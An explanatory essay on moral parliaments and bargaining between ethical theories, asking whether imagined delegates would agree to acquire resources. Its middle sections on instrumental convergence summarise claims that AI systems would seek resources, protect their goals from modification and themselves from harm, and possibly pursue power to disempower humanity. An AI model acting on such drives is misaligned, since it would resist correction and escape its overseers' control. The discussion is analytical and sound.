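# Moral parliaments and resource acquisition as a compromise between ethical theories

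## Moral uncertainty, the moral parliament and the question about resources

A moral parliament is a way of making decisions when one does not know which ethical theory is correct. The decision-maker imagines an assembly in which every theory they find plausible has delegates, with more delegates for more plausible theories. The delegates bargain and vote, and the decision-maker acts on the result. Philosophers have worked on the idea since 2006, mainly as an alternative to averaging the theories' verdicts.

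Nearly all delegates could use more money, influence or know-how, even when their aims are very different. Acquiring resources is therefore an obvious candidate for a compromise between ethical theories. Whether it works depends a good deal on how the delegates bargain and on what happens if they fail to agree.

### Deciding without knowing which theory is right

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, describe a woman called Alice who has £20 to spend. She could eat at a pleasant restaurant, or she could pay for four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Even if she is certain of these facts, she may not know whether she has to give the money away, because she doesn't know how much she owes to distant strangers. Learning more about malaria would not answer that question. Alice faces moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which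 ethical theory is correct rather than about the facts.

Her credence in a theory is the probability she gives to its being correct. An option's choiceworthiness according to a theory is how strongly the theory favours it, all things considered. Some theories only rank the options. Others also imply how much better one option is than another, and for these we can write choiceworthiness as a number. We pick the zero and the unit for convenience, as we do when we measure temperature in degrees.

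The most popular rule for combining the two is maximizing expected choiceworthiness, or MEC. For each option *a*, Alice multiplies its choiceworthiness on each theory by her credence in that theory, and adds up:

expected choiceworthiness of *a* = p₁ × CW₁(a) + p₂ × CW₂(a) + …

She then chooses the option with the highest total. Say she has 80% credence in a lenient view, on which the restaurant scores 5 and the nets score 4, and 20% credence in a strict view, on which the restaurant scores 0 and the nets score 50. The restaurant totals 4 and the nets total 13.2, so she should buy the nets, even though she thinks the lenient view is four times as likely to be correct. MacAskill and colleagues defend this by analogy with expected utility theory, the standard way to handle uncertainty about facts. They see no good reason to handle moral uncertainty differently.

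The sum only makes sense if a point on the lenient view's scale is worth the same as a point on the strict view's. Philosophers call this an intertheoretic comparison, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* treats the difficulty of making one as a central problem of the field. Critics of MEC also worry that a theory with a tiny credence could dominate the sum if the stakes it posits are enormous. The parliament is meant to avoid both problems.

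### How the parliament reaches a decision

Nick Bostrom suggested the parliament in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord, according to Newberry and Ord (2021). Their paper, *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, finally set out the proposal at length. Until then it had circulated as a blog post, *Moral uncertainty*, in which Bostrom (2009) offered the parliament as a kind of metaphor that he and Ord thought roughly right and somewhat under-determined.

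In the simplest case, a moral parliament has 100 delegates, and each theory gets one delegate per percentage point of credence. Each delegate ranks outcomes exactly as their theory does and has no other loyalties. Because seats depend only on credence, a theory can't gain delegates by treating every issue as high-stakes. It also makes no difference whether utilitarianism has 90 delegates or ten slightly different versions of it have nine each, as long as all 90 delegates want the same thing on the question at hand.

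Then the delegates negotiate. They may trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise that is nobody's favourite.

The delegates then vote. Newberry and Ord tentatively prefer an unusual method, proportional chances voting, in which each delegate casts one vote and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. The method is meant to give the majority a reason to bargain. For example, a donor might have 60% credence in a theory that favours a poverty charity and 40% in a theory that favours an animal charity. Each group of delegates scores its own charity at 10, the other group's at 0 and a third charity at 8. Under ordinary majority rule, the 60 poverty delegates out of 100 win without having to bargain. Under proportional chances voting without a deal, the poverty delegates can expect a score of 6 (a 60% chance of 10)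 and the animal delegates can expect 4. Both groups do better if they all vote for the third charity, which gives each group 8.

The drawback of a lottery is that it would occasionally pick an option almost nobody supports. Bostrom and Ord avoid this by deceiving the delegates, who bargain and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide. The decision-maker then takes whichever option got the most votes. Real politicians would eventually see through this, but the delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they don't.

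The trick works only when the delegates have something to trade. Without the donor's third charity, the vote splits 60 to 40, the poverty charity wins outright, and the animal delegates gain nothing from the 40% chance they thought they had. A commenter on *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a forum post that invited readers to formalize the idea, gave a harsher case with one decision and two options. A slightly more probable theory mildly prefers the option that its rival regards as vastly worse, and that option wins. The post also reproduces a comment by Bostrom conceding that the model was "far from a complete formal model". He and Ord wanted to rule out blackmail between delegates but had not fully specified it, and they had no rule for setting the agenda.

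Small parties do better when the parliament has several decisions to make. Bostrom imagines someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare. The utilitarian delegates concede nearly every issue in return for getting their way on the few they care about most. The person lives selfishly but donates some of their income to research on existential risks.

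### Kira's Dinner

Newberry and Ord illustrate the procedure with Kira, a woman ordering dinner. She would enjoy the pork pie most, then the linguine with clams, then the lentil curry. She divides her credence between four views. On Human Welfare, only the welfare of people matters. On Vertebrate Welfare, pigs matter too but clams hardly do, and on Animal Welfare, clams matter as well. No Pork flatly prohibits eating pork.

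| View | Delegates | Pork pie | Linguine with clams | Lentil curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40 | permissible | impermissible | impermissible |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 30 | impermissible | permissible | impermissible |
| Animal Welfare | 10 | impermissible | impermissible | permissible |
| No Pork | 20 | impermissible | permissible | permissible |

(The welfare views permit only the option that does the most good, which is why the curry is impermissible on Human Welfare. It's a slightly worse dinner.)

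If Kira followed the view she finds most probable, she would eat the pork pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would have the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. In the parliament, 60 delegates strongly oppose the pork, and the ten from Animal Welfare oppose the clams about as strongly. Nobody strongly objects to the curry, though few rank it first. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly settle on the curry, and they expect MEC to lead to the same choice.

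That is a judgement about how the talks would go, since the example comes without numbers. If only this dinner is at stake, the 40 Human Welfare delegates have no reason to vote for the curry. It is their last choice, though only by a little, so any lottery over the three dishes is at least as good for them as getting the curry for certain. The other 60 delegates could agree on the curry among themselves and win the vote 60 to 40, though the Vertebrate Welfare delegates, who slightly prefer the linguine, might want a small favour in return. The rules also allow the Human Welfare delegates to trade their votes for support on another motion, such as how Kira spends her holidays, but then all the delegates would be accepting a package that includes the curry rather than the curry alone.

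### Gains from a deal

Economists would call a change a Pareto improvement if it made no delegate worse off and at least one better off, each by their own theory's ranking. The outcome if the delegates fail to agree is called the disagreement point, and each delegate compares any proposed deal with it. In Kira's case, the curry alone is not a Pareto improvement on the lottery that the delegates expect, because the Human Welfare delegates lose a little, but adding a concession to them might make it one.

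*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) gives a cleaner case. Jane is giving away her savings. She is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which favours funding a fertility programme, and anti-natalism, which favours funding contraception. If each theory's delegate spends half the money on their favourite programme, the two programmes cancel out, and both delegates regard the result as no better than doing nothing. This is the disagreement point, which both score at 0. Both also think malaria nets do some good. In the paper, giving all the money to nets is worth 3 to each delegate, and giving it all to that delegate's favourite programme is worth 10. Funding nets is therefore a Pareto improvement over splitting the money, and the delegates should agree to fund them, although each regards nets as second best.

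Often several deals would leave everyone better off, and then the delegates need a way to choose between them. The usual answer in bargaining theory is the Nash bargaining solution, after the mathematician John Nash. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, adapted it to ethical theories by weighting each one by its credence. The delegates choose the option *a* that makes this product as large as possible:

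(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × …

Here uᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness of option *a* according to theory *i*, dᵢ is the disagreement point's choiceworthiness according to the same theory, and pᵢ is the decision-maker's credence in that theory. The decision-maker considers only options that are at least as choiceworthy as the disagreement point according to every theory.

Suppose a utilitarian delegate scores the disagreement point at 10 and a Kantian delegate scores it at 20. An even-handed deal would take them to 14 and 24, a gain of 4 each. A lopsided deal would take them to 12 and 26, gains of 2 and 6. With equal credence in the two theories, the even-handed deal gives 4^0.5 × 4^0.5 = 4, and the lopsided one gives 2^0.5 × 6^0.5, or about 3.46. The even-handed deal wins, although the gains add up to 8 either way. Now lower the credence in utilitarianism to 25% and raise the credence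 in Kantianism to 75%. The even-handed deal still gives 4, but the lopsided one gives 2^0.25 × 6^0.75, about 4.56, and wins. (The switch comes when credence in Kantianism passes roughly 63%.)

The product never puts the two theories on a common scale. If the Kantian delegate multiplied all their scores by 100, the product for every deal would grow by the same factor and the winner would stay the same. Similarly, a theory doesn't get more seats in the parliament by assigning larger scores. The formula also resembles the parliament in that splitting a theory into two identical copies changes nothing, because x^0.2 × x^0.3 = x^0.5.

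The formula also tends to favour compromise options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider two theories, each of which assigns 1 to its own favourite option, 0 to the other theory's favourite and 0.7 to a third option. The disagreement point is 0 for both. For any credence between 30% and 70%, the Nash solution is the third option rather than either favourite or any lottery between them.

Some evidence suggests that people share the taste. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked participants to pick the best compromise between three equally large groups affected by a health policy. In one scenario, a proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $101 for two of the groups and $1 for the third, while another cut it by $51 for everybody. Adding up the savings favours the unequal proposal, 203 to 153, while multiplying them favours the equal one, 132,651 to 10,201. Where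 the two methods disagreed, participants strongly preferred the proposal that multiplication favoured. However, they were judging between groups of patients, and someone might well think that fairness to patients matters in a way that fairness to theories doesn't. The methods also disagreed in only about 17% of cases when the researchers drew the numbers at random.

The Nash solution is much more definite than Bostrom's assembly, because it gives an answer without debate or voting once the inputs are fixed. But someone has to choose the disagreement point, since imaginary delegates have no real fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates, including the worst available result for each theory, doing nothing, and a lottery in which each theory gets its favourite option with a probability equal to its credence (the "random dictator").

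### The question about resources

In the examples so far, the delegates decide how to use what they already have, but they could also vote to get more. Resource acquisition means gaining money, materials, influence or capabilities that can serve many purposes later. Kira might take a better-paid job, or Jane might invest her savings for ten years and put off the argument about children. A total utilitarian and an anti-natalist could both find uses for a larger fund. It is less obvious what use a No Pork delegate would have for one, or how Jane's delegates would feel about a larger fund that the other side might spend.

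In bargaining theory terms, the proposal is that acquiring resources leaves every delegate at least as well off as they would be at the disagreement point, whatever their theory values. Would every delegate accept this option, and is it the only one they would all accept?

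## The view that delegates will agree to acquire resources

The most optimistic answer is that every delegate would accept the proposal and that the parliament would normally settle on it. No published work seems to argue this from start to finish, so anyone who wants to assess the argument has to assemble it from parts. In its strongest form it runs roughly like this:

1. Each delegate cares only about their own theory's ranking.
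2. With more resources, almost any delegate could bring about outcomes that rank higher by their theory.
3. The delegates can agree to acquire resources before they agree on what to do with them.
4. Delegates who expect a lottery look for an option that suits all of them nearly as well as getting their own way.
5. Acquiring resources is such an option, and usually the best one available. So the delegates will vote for it.

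The idea of delegates comes from Bostrom's 2009 sketch. The claim that nearly everyone can use more resources comes from two works on artificial intelligence, Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2009) and Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The idea that delegates will want to compromise comes from Newberry and Ord, who define a good compromise as one that leaves all parties almost as happy as if they had got their way entirely.

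The idea that the dispute over ultimate aims can be postponed is harder to attribute to anyone. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on how good the future is likely to be, comes close. It notes that people with very different worldviews agree on the value of goods like health, wealth and autonomy, but doubts that this shows them converging on the same ultimate aims. That doubt doesn't undermine the argument about delegates, which only requires them to postpone their dispute.

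The claim that acquiring resources is usually the best shared option is also doubtful. Jane's delegates can already agree on malaria nets, so investing her savings would have to be better than buying nets, not just better than a stalemate.

### A budget that doubles

The argument works best in a simple case. Two delegates have 50 seats each, and the decision-maker has a budget of 1. One delegate cares only about preventing blindness and the other only about restoring peat bogs, and each scores an outcome by how much money goes to their cause. If the decision-maker invests the money at 7% a year, it doubles in about ten years.

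| What the parliament does | Blindness delegate | Peat bog delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Splits the budget now | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Holds a lottery now for the whole budget | 0.5 on average | 0.5 on average |
| Waits, then splits the doubled budget | 1 | 1 |

Waiting and then splitting is a Pareto improvement on both alternatives. It gives each delegate as much as they would get by winning all of today's budget, which is about as good as a compromise can be by Newberry and Ord's definition. The Nash bargaining solution also selects this option. If the disagreement point is the lottery, each delegate gains 0.5 by waiting, and the product is 0.5^0.5 × 0.5^0.5 = 0.5. Splitting the money today gives neither delegate any gain over the lottery, so its product is 0.

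Both delegates would also still prefer to wait if there were some chance of losing the whole fund, as long as that chance was below 50%. Delay could be a bigger problem than this risk. A delegate who thinks that a pound spent on eye operations today does more than twice as much good as a pound spent in ten years will want to spend it today. That view is plausible, since people go blind in the meantime.

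The example is a little too easy, though. The Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* describes an internal bargaining model in which each theory's agent receives a share of the decision-maker's resources in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in that theory. Under that model, each of our two delegates would own half the budget and would keep it without needing the other's agreement.

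Agreement matters more when the decision-maker can't acquire resources in fractions. Kira can't send 40% of herself to a better-paid job. She takes it or she doesn't, and the delegates who would rather she spent her time on something else have to live with the result. (The example also assumes that the delegates will still share equally in ten years' time and that neither cause undoes the other.)

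### Instrumental convergence

Omohundro's work on AI offers one reason to expect nearly every theory to have a use for more money. Omohundro argued that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would end up with much the same architecture through learning and self-improvement. An earlier abstract, on the page *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), lists what Omohundro expected such systems to try to do: improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

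Bostrom named the general idea instrumental convergence. A goal is convergent if reaching it would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Many intelligent agents will probably pursue such goals. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People in modern societies have no drive to file tax returns, for example, but filing them is a fairly convergent goal because it averts trouble that would interfere with almost anything else they want.

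Bostrom deliberately chose examples of agents that seem to have little use for more resources. An agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips could still use extra resources to check its count repeatedly. An agent that cares only about one small region of space could use materials from elsewhere to defend it. The benefits shrink fast, but the agent has a reason to keep acquiring resources as long as it has nothing better to do and the drawbacks are small enough.

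Bostrom's qualifications are also important. Acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for agents that lack an easy way to gather them or turn them into something useful, or for agents whose competitors have already taken everything within reach.

Moral delegates fit this picture better than people do. Making money takes time that most people also want for leisure, whereas a delegate for total utilitarianism has no leisure to give up. Even the No Pork delegate, which seemed to have no use for a larger fund, could pay someone to check the ingredients of Kira's curry. But that delegate would gain so little from the money that it would give up almost nothing to get it. A theory can therefore satisfy the second premise even if its delegate gains so little from resources that it would reject the plan over a small drawback.

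### Tarsney's theorems

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally, but Tarsney (2025) sought a formal proof in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. Tarsney considers an agent working through a decision tree, in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome. The agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

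We don't know what the agent wants, so Tarsney draws its goals at random, in a way that favours no outcome in advance and leaves every set of goals possible. Tarsney excludes only agents that are indifferent between all outcomes. The agent maximizes expected utility, so it picks whichever lottery is best on average given its goals.

Suppose an agent can give any one of three outcomes a 40% chance, leaving 30% for each of the others. With more money, it could give any one of them a 60% chance, leaving 20% for each of the others. The money expands the agent's options toward all three outcomes, and Tarsney proves that an agent offered this kind of expansion will take it with probability 1.

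If the money helps with only one of the three outcomes, some agents will have no use for it. Tarsney proves that in that case a random agent is more likely than not, but not certain, to choose the money. Something similar holds for some wider ranges that don't contain the narrower one but would if we relabelled the outcomes. For example, an agent might have to choose between a path on which it can pick either of two outcomes and a path that ends in a coin toss between two others. The first path gives it more power, but an agent that prefers both of the coin toss's outcomes will take the second.

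An acquisition that each theory is more likely than not to favour may still not be a Pareto improvement. If five theories each have an independent 80% chance of favouring it, the chance that all five do is 0.8^5, or about 33%. Only an expansion in every direction guarantees that all the theories will favour it. Tarsney thinks of money, energy and computing power as expansions of this kind, but concedes that this takes "quite a bit of idealization".

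Tarsney also proves a limit on the whole approach. Without knowing something about an agent's goals, we can't rank every pair of options by power in a way that predicts which of them a random agent will probably choose. The proof compares two kinds of power. With ten outcomes, they look like this:

- Blocking: the agent rules out one outcome, and the other nine become equally likely.
- Boosting: the agent raises one outcome's chance to 3 in 12, and the other nine get 1 in 12 each.

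Whether blocking or boosting is more useful depends on the agent. An agent that scores one outcome at 0 and the rest at 1 would rather block, because it gets 1 from blocking and about 0.92 from boosting. If it instead scores one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, it would rather boost, which gives it 0.25 compared with about 0.11 from blocking.

Ethical theories differ in a similar way. A theory on which preventing atrocities matters most is like the agent that is happy with nine outcomes out of ten, while a theory on which only a few futures are any good is like the agent that is happy with one. Their delegates could both vote for "more resources" and then disagree about which kind to acquire, because the first wants protection against bad outcomes and the second wants risky investments with a small chance of very large returns.

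However, this is a problem about predicting the behaviour of agents whose goals we don't know, and a decision-maker knows which theories have seats. They can ask how each theory ranks a particular job or investment, but they can no longer skip this step by assuming that any theory would agree to acquire resources.

A more awkward difference is that Tarsney's agent keeps the power it acquires. A delegate who votes for a larger budget gains nothing unless they have some say in how the decision-maker spends it. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza together, all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody loses by it. If they want different things and won't defer, one friend's power must come at least partly at another's expense. In the doubling example, the equal split ensures that every delegate gains from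 the larger budget, but nothing in the theorems ensures this.

### Two doubts about convergence

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that resources can be useful without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but that doesn't mean they should try to become billionaires, since the attempt takes years and usually fails. An agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by gathering resources first. Gallow also proves that, in a one-off decision, randomly drawn desires are equally likely to favour either of any two acts. The same holds for any two complete plans if the agent picks a plan at the start and sticks to it. Acquiring resources therefore appears no more likely to be favoured than any alternative.

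The best reply is that a first step can be likely even when no complete plan is. In Gallow's own example, an agent is offered a series of prizes. Each day it can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Suppose there are ten prizes, each equally likely to be the one the agent wants most. Each plan then has only a 10% chance of being the best, but nine of the ten begin with waiting, so there is a 90% chance that the agent should wait on the first day. Acquiring resources looks similar if many more plans begin with it than with spending.

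Gallow accepts that an agent with random desires is more likely to make choices that allow more choices later, but denies that this amounts to favouring resources or survival. For example, if an agent gets another decision each time it survives a round of Russian roulette, more of its plans may begin with playing than with stopping.

The point about costs is harder to answer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the exact conditions under which more options can't hurt: the old options have to remain available, keep their value and cost nothing extra. But acquiring resources takes time and may provoke other people. So the claim that theories can use more means is close to a truism if the means are free, but we have to check it case by case if they aren't.

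Tarsney answers the charge of triviality by arguing that an agent that strictly gains from more power will also give up or risk something to get it. This is true of our two delegates, who would accept almost a 50% chance of losing the fund, but the argument doesn't help much with the No Pork delegate.

Thorstad (2026) grants in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that money would serve many of his goals, but says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An agent with several values therefore won't necessarily pursue something just because it is useful. Thorstad mainly argues against a much stronger claim, that a wide range of AI agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

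The argument about delegates doesn't require anything so drastic, and the point about bank robbery weakens it less than one might expect. Each delegate represents only one theory. The scruples that stop Thorstad from robbing a bank belong to other delegates, who also vote (or to the same delegate, if its theory includes them). A motion to rob a bank would fail because too many delegates would lose by it, but they might well agree to ask for a raise.

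Thorstad also objects that we can infer little about how a particular agent will behave from facts about most possible value systems. That seems right, and it is another reason to look at the theories that have seats in the parliament instead of relying on theorems about random goals.

By contrast, *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) conjectures that the dangerous kind of instrumental goal is linked to moral certainty. An agent with one very specific objective can expect others to get in its way, so it has a reason to deprive them of the ability to act, while an agent that is unsure what is right is much more likely to tolerate them. If so, a decision-maker with a parliament may be less inclined to acquire resources than any of the delegates, each of whom behaves as if their own theory were certain. But an agent can tolerate its rivals and still save money,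 and being unsure what to spend it on is a fairly ordinary reason to save.

### Drexler and very large gains

In the doubling example, each delegate ends up with twice as much. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in a 2018 talk in London that much larger gains would change how rivals deal with one another. He returned to the argument in a 2024 essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. When the stock of resources is fixed, one party's gain is another's loss. Drexler expects AI and automation to expand the stock enormously, and thinks that parties who foresee this will find sharing safer than fighting.

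Suppose two parties start with 0.5 each. They can share the larger stock equally, or one can try to take 90% of it.

| | Stock grows by 50% | Stock grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.75 each | 500 each |
| One party takes 90% | 1.35 and 0.15 | 900 and 100 |
| Risk of conflict at which taking 90% stops paying | 59% | 8% |

The losing party ends up with much less than it has now if resources grow by 50%, but with 200 times as much if they grow a thousandfold. Even 5% of the thousandfold stock would be 100 times as large as half of the present stock.

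Following Drexler, the last row of the table measures value on a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling of a party's holdings is worth the same. It also assumes that a conflict would leave each party with the 0.5 it started with. On these assumptions, a party that expects thousandfold growth shouldn't try to take 90% if there is even a one-in-ten chance that the other party will fight.

This is because the party now has far more to lose, while the temptation to take 90% instead of half is unchanged. On a logarithmic scale, the extra value of doing so is the same in both columns, since 90% of any stock is 1.8 times as much as half of it. In a footnote to the essay, Drexler adds that real people would care much more about doubling their present income than about doubling an enormous windfall, in which case the temptation shrinks too.

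Drexler is writing about individuals, companies and states, and only part of the argument applies to ethical theories. The case for acquiring the resources applies easily, because a delegate with a real use for them would, other things being equal, much rather have 5% of a thousand times today's resources than half of today's.

The case for sharing the resources afterwards is weaker, because it depends on diminishing returns. A second million pounds does less for a person than the first, but on total utilitarianism a second million happy lives are worth as much as the first million. If a delegate values resources in proportion to their quantity, taking 90% of the thousandfold stock remains worthwhile until the risk of conflict reaches about 44%, instead of 8%.

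Delegates can't go to war, either. Drexler said in the talk that "greed brings risk", but that holds only if somebody can fight back, and the parliament's inventors wanted to rule out even blackmail. The lottery that delegates expect replaces some of the missing risk. Suppose it gave a delegate an even chance of getting either 90% or 10% of the thousandfold stock. A delegate who values resources logarithmically would rate this gamble the same as a guaranteed 300, and so would prefer an equal share of 500. A delegate who values resources in proportion to their amount would rate the gamble at 500 and have no reason to prefer sharing.

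Some of Drexler's supporting points do apply to ethical theories. Drexler notes that some desires have a limit, and the demands of some theories do too. People can also share information without using it up, and better medical knowledge would help almost any delegate whose theory gives weight to human welfare.

In the talk, Drexler suggested that extreme abundance could end poverty while leaving everyone's relative position unchanged. Billionaires would build starships, while the world's poorest people would have only orbital spacecraft. An egalitarian delegate might object to the remaining inequality.

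Finally, few moral parliaments will deliberate about a thousandfold gain. At 7% a year, Jane's savings would take about 102 years to grow that much. Doubling is more realistic, but it offers much less protection to a delegate who ends up with a small share. Someone who gets 10% of a doubled budget has 20% of the original budget, when they could have had 50% by insisting on an equal split today.

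## The view that agreement depends on how the resources will be used

The second view is that the delegates can't sensibly decide whether to acquire more resources until they have some idea who will use the proceeds, and for what. For example, a delegate would lose by giving up half of today's budget for 10% of a doubled one. Depending on how the delegates expect the larger fund to be divided, acquisition could be a Pareto improvement on spending today's money or could leave some of them worse off. They will therefore agree to it if they settle the later use at the same time, and otherwise only if each of them already expects to get enough from the larger fund.

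(Expectations alone can produce an agreement, but a shaky one. Two delegates who each expect to end up with 70% of the fund will both vote to build it up, and at least one of them is wrong.)

### The smallest share a delegate will accept

Suppose a delegate values money in proportion to the amount that goes to their cause. Let *s* be the share of today's budget that they could spend now, *g* the factor by which the fund will grow, and *w* the value they place on a pound spent later compared with a pound spent today. A delegate may have a low *w* because their cause is urgent, or because the fund might vanish before anyone spends it.

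Spending now is worth *s* to this delegate. Waiting for a share *t* of the larger fund is worth *w* × *g* × *t*. They should therefore agree to wait if

t ≥ s / (w × g)

The delegates have one fund to divide, so they can put off all their spending only if these minimum shares add up to no more than 1.

Take a fund that doubles, and two delegates who could each spend half of it today.

| Delegate's weight on later use | Smallest acceptable share of the doubled fund |
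|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.625 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 |

A patient delegate with a weight of 1 can make a deal with an urgent one whose weight is 0.4. Their minimum shares add up to 0.875, which leaves an eighth of the fund to negotiate over. The urgent delegate must get the larger share, because an equal split would be worth only 0.4 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.4 to them, and they could have had 0.5 by spending now. If the urgent delegate's weight is only 0.2, they would need 125% of the doubled fund, so no share of it would make up for the delay.

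In other words, the fund has to grow by a factor of at least s₁/w₁ + s₂/w₂ + …, which is 1.75 for the first pair and 3 for the second. At 7% a year, a fund takes about 16 years to triple, though the urgent delegate would presumably care even less about money in 16 years than about money in ten. Enormous gains make the condition easy to meet. If the fund grows a thousandfold, the patient delegate will accept 0.05% of it, and even the delegate with a weight of 0.2 will accept 0.25%.

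A deal to postpone all spending can be possible and still be worse than dividing the money. In the case with a weight of 0.4, the urgent delegate could spend their half today, for a value of 0.5, while the patient delegate invests the other half, for a value of 1. If they postpone everything and the urgent delegate gets the minimum share of 0.625, that delegate is no better off and the patient delegate gets only 0.75. Money meant for the urgent cause loses value by waiting, because the amount doubles but each pound is worth only 0.4 as much. Postponing everything is therefore mainly useful when the decision-maker can't divide the decision, as with Kira's better-paid job.

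When the money is divisible, delegates can trade on their difference in patience. *Convergence and Compromise* lists differing time preferences among the reasons why groups with different values would still trade in a technologically advanced society. Suppose the decision-maker will spend half the fund now and invest the other half until it doubles, and both delegates have an equal claim on each part. Each delegate then gets 0.25 now and 0.5 later, which is worth 0.45 to the urgent delegate and 0.75 to the patient one. If the urgent delegate instead takes all the early money and the patient one takes all the late money, their shares are worth 0.5 and 1 to them, respectively.

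How the fund will be divided later also affects the vote today. Take the donor whose delegates split 60 to 40 between a poverty charity and an animal charity, leaving out the third charity. If the donor will double the budget and then divide it in proportion to credence, both groups of delegates gain. If a later majority vote will decide, the animal delegates can expect nothing, so no amount of growth would persuade them to give up a 40% share today unless they were promised a share of the larger fund and believed the promise.

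### Delegates who undo each other's work

The acceptance rule assumes that delegates care only about their own spending. Jane's delegates also care a great deal about each other's. In the example that Kaczmarek and colleagues call Procreation, Jane's savings would lead to two more births if she funded the fertility programme and two fewer if she funded contraception. Let *f*, *c* and *m* be the fractions of her savings that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets. The two theories then score the result as follows:

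total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m

anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

The formulas are linear because Jane's savings are tiny compared with what the world already spends on each cause, so twice the donation should have about twice the effect.

Suppose each delegate controls half the money. The table gives the utilitarian delegate's score first.

| | Anti-natalist funds contraception | Anti-natalist funds nets |
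|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian funds fertility** | 0 and 0 | 6.5 and −3.5 |
| **Utilitarian funds nets** | −3.5 and 6.5 | 3 and 3 |

The utilitarian does better by funding fertility whatever the anti-natalist does, getting 6.5 rather than 3 if the anti-natalist doesn't fund contraception, and 0 rather than −3.5 if they do. The same reasoning leads the anti-natalist to fund contraception, so each ends up with 0, although both would prefer the outcome where each gets 3. Kaczmarek and colleagues call this an Each-We Dilemma, the philosopher Derek Parfit's term for a situation in which each party does the best they can individually but they do worse together.

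The delegates benefit from a binding deal, but not from merely knowing what the other wants. With the disagreement point at 0 for both, the Nash solution maximizes the product of their scores. Adding the two formulas cancels the fertility and contraception terms and leaves 6*m*, so the scores never total more than 6. Their product is therefore largest when both are 3, which requires Jane to put everything into nets.

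Kaczmarek and colleagues keep Jane's budget fixed, but we can double it by letting the fractions add up to 2.

| | Today's savings | Doubled savings |
|---|---|---|
| Each delegate funds their favourite programme | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Both agree on nets | 3 and 3 | 6 and 6 |

The extra money is worthless to both delegates unless they strike a bargain over its use. Without one, they would have no reason to give up anything for it, even though each would want a larger budget if acting alone. This is a problem for the simple argument from instrumental convergence. By contrast, in Torn Up, another of the paper's cases, Jane is choosing between deworming pills and soup kitchens. Neither charity interferes with the other, so doubling the budget doubles what each delegate gets, even without a bargain.

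Jane's delegates can take 3 each from nets today. If they wait instead, they are counting on making the same deal again later. Waiting gives each of them 6 if the deal holds and 0 if it doesn't, so if they care equally about later results, they should wait only if they think the deal has at least a 50% chance of holding.

That assumes the two delegates remain evenly matched. Suppose Jane's credence in total utilitarianism rises to 60% while her savings grow, and the delegates fail to make a deal. The utilitarian puts 1.2 into fertility and scores 4, while the anti-natalist puts 0.8 into contraception and scores −4. The anti-natalist would have been better off if Jane had lost the money. A thousandfold gain makes things worse, because the scores depend on the difference between the amounts the two delegates spend. Even with 49.9% of such a fund, the anti-natalist would score −20. Drexler's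 point that a small share of an enormous stock is better than a large share of a small one doesn't help a delegate whose opponent spends the rest undoing their work.

More resources can end some disputes between delegates. In another of the paper's cases, floodwater threatens ten giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. The decision-maker can save all the animals in one shaft by blocking it, which dooms the others, or leave both shafts open and save six giraffes and 12 canaries. On Peter Singer's theory, a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, while on Shelly Kagan's it counts a quarter as much. Tossing a coin over which shaft to block gives expected scores of 15 for Singer's delegate and 7.5 for Kagan's. Both delegates would rather leave the shafts open, which gives them 18 and 9. But with enough bricks and helpers, the decision-maker could seal both shafts and save every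 animal (assuming the water then went somewhere harmless), for scores of 30 and 15. That would end the dispute, because these delegates disagree only about what to give up. More resources wouldn't end the dispute in Jane's case, because her delegates disagree about whether a birth is good or bad.

### More options can leave a delegate worse off

Under the Nash solution, having more options can hurt the delegates even if they aren't opposed and are certain to make a deal.

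Suppose two delegates represent theories with equal credence, and both score the disagreement point at 0. They can choose between three options, or lotteries over them, with scores of (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0). The Nash solution selects the middle option because it has the largest product of scores, about 0.56. The decision-maker then acquires resources that add an option worth (1, 0.7). Its product is 0.7, so the Nash solution now selects it, and the second delegate's score drops from 0.75 to 0.7. This happens even though the original options are still available, and a lottery between (0, 1) and the new option could keep the first delegate at 0.75 and raise the second to 0.775. If the second delegate foresees the bargaining outcome, it should vote against acquiring the resources.

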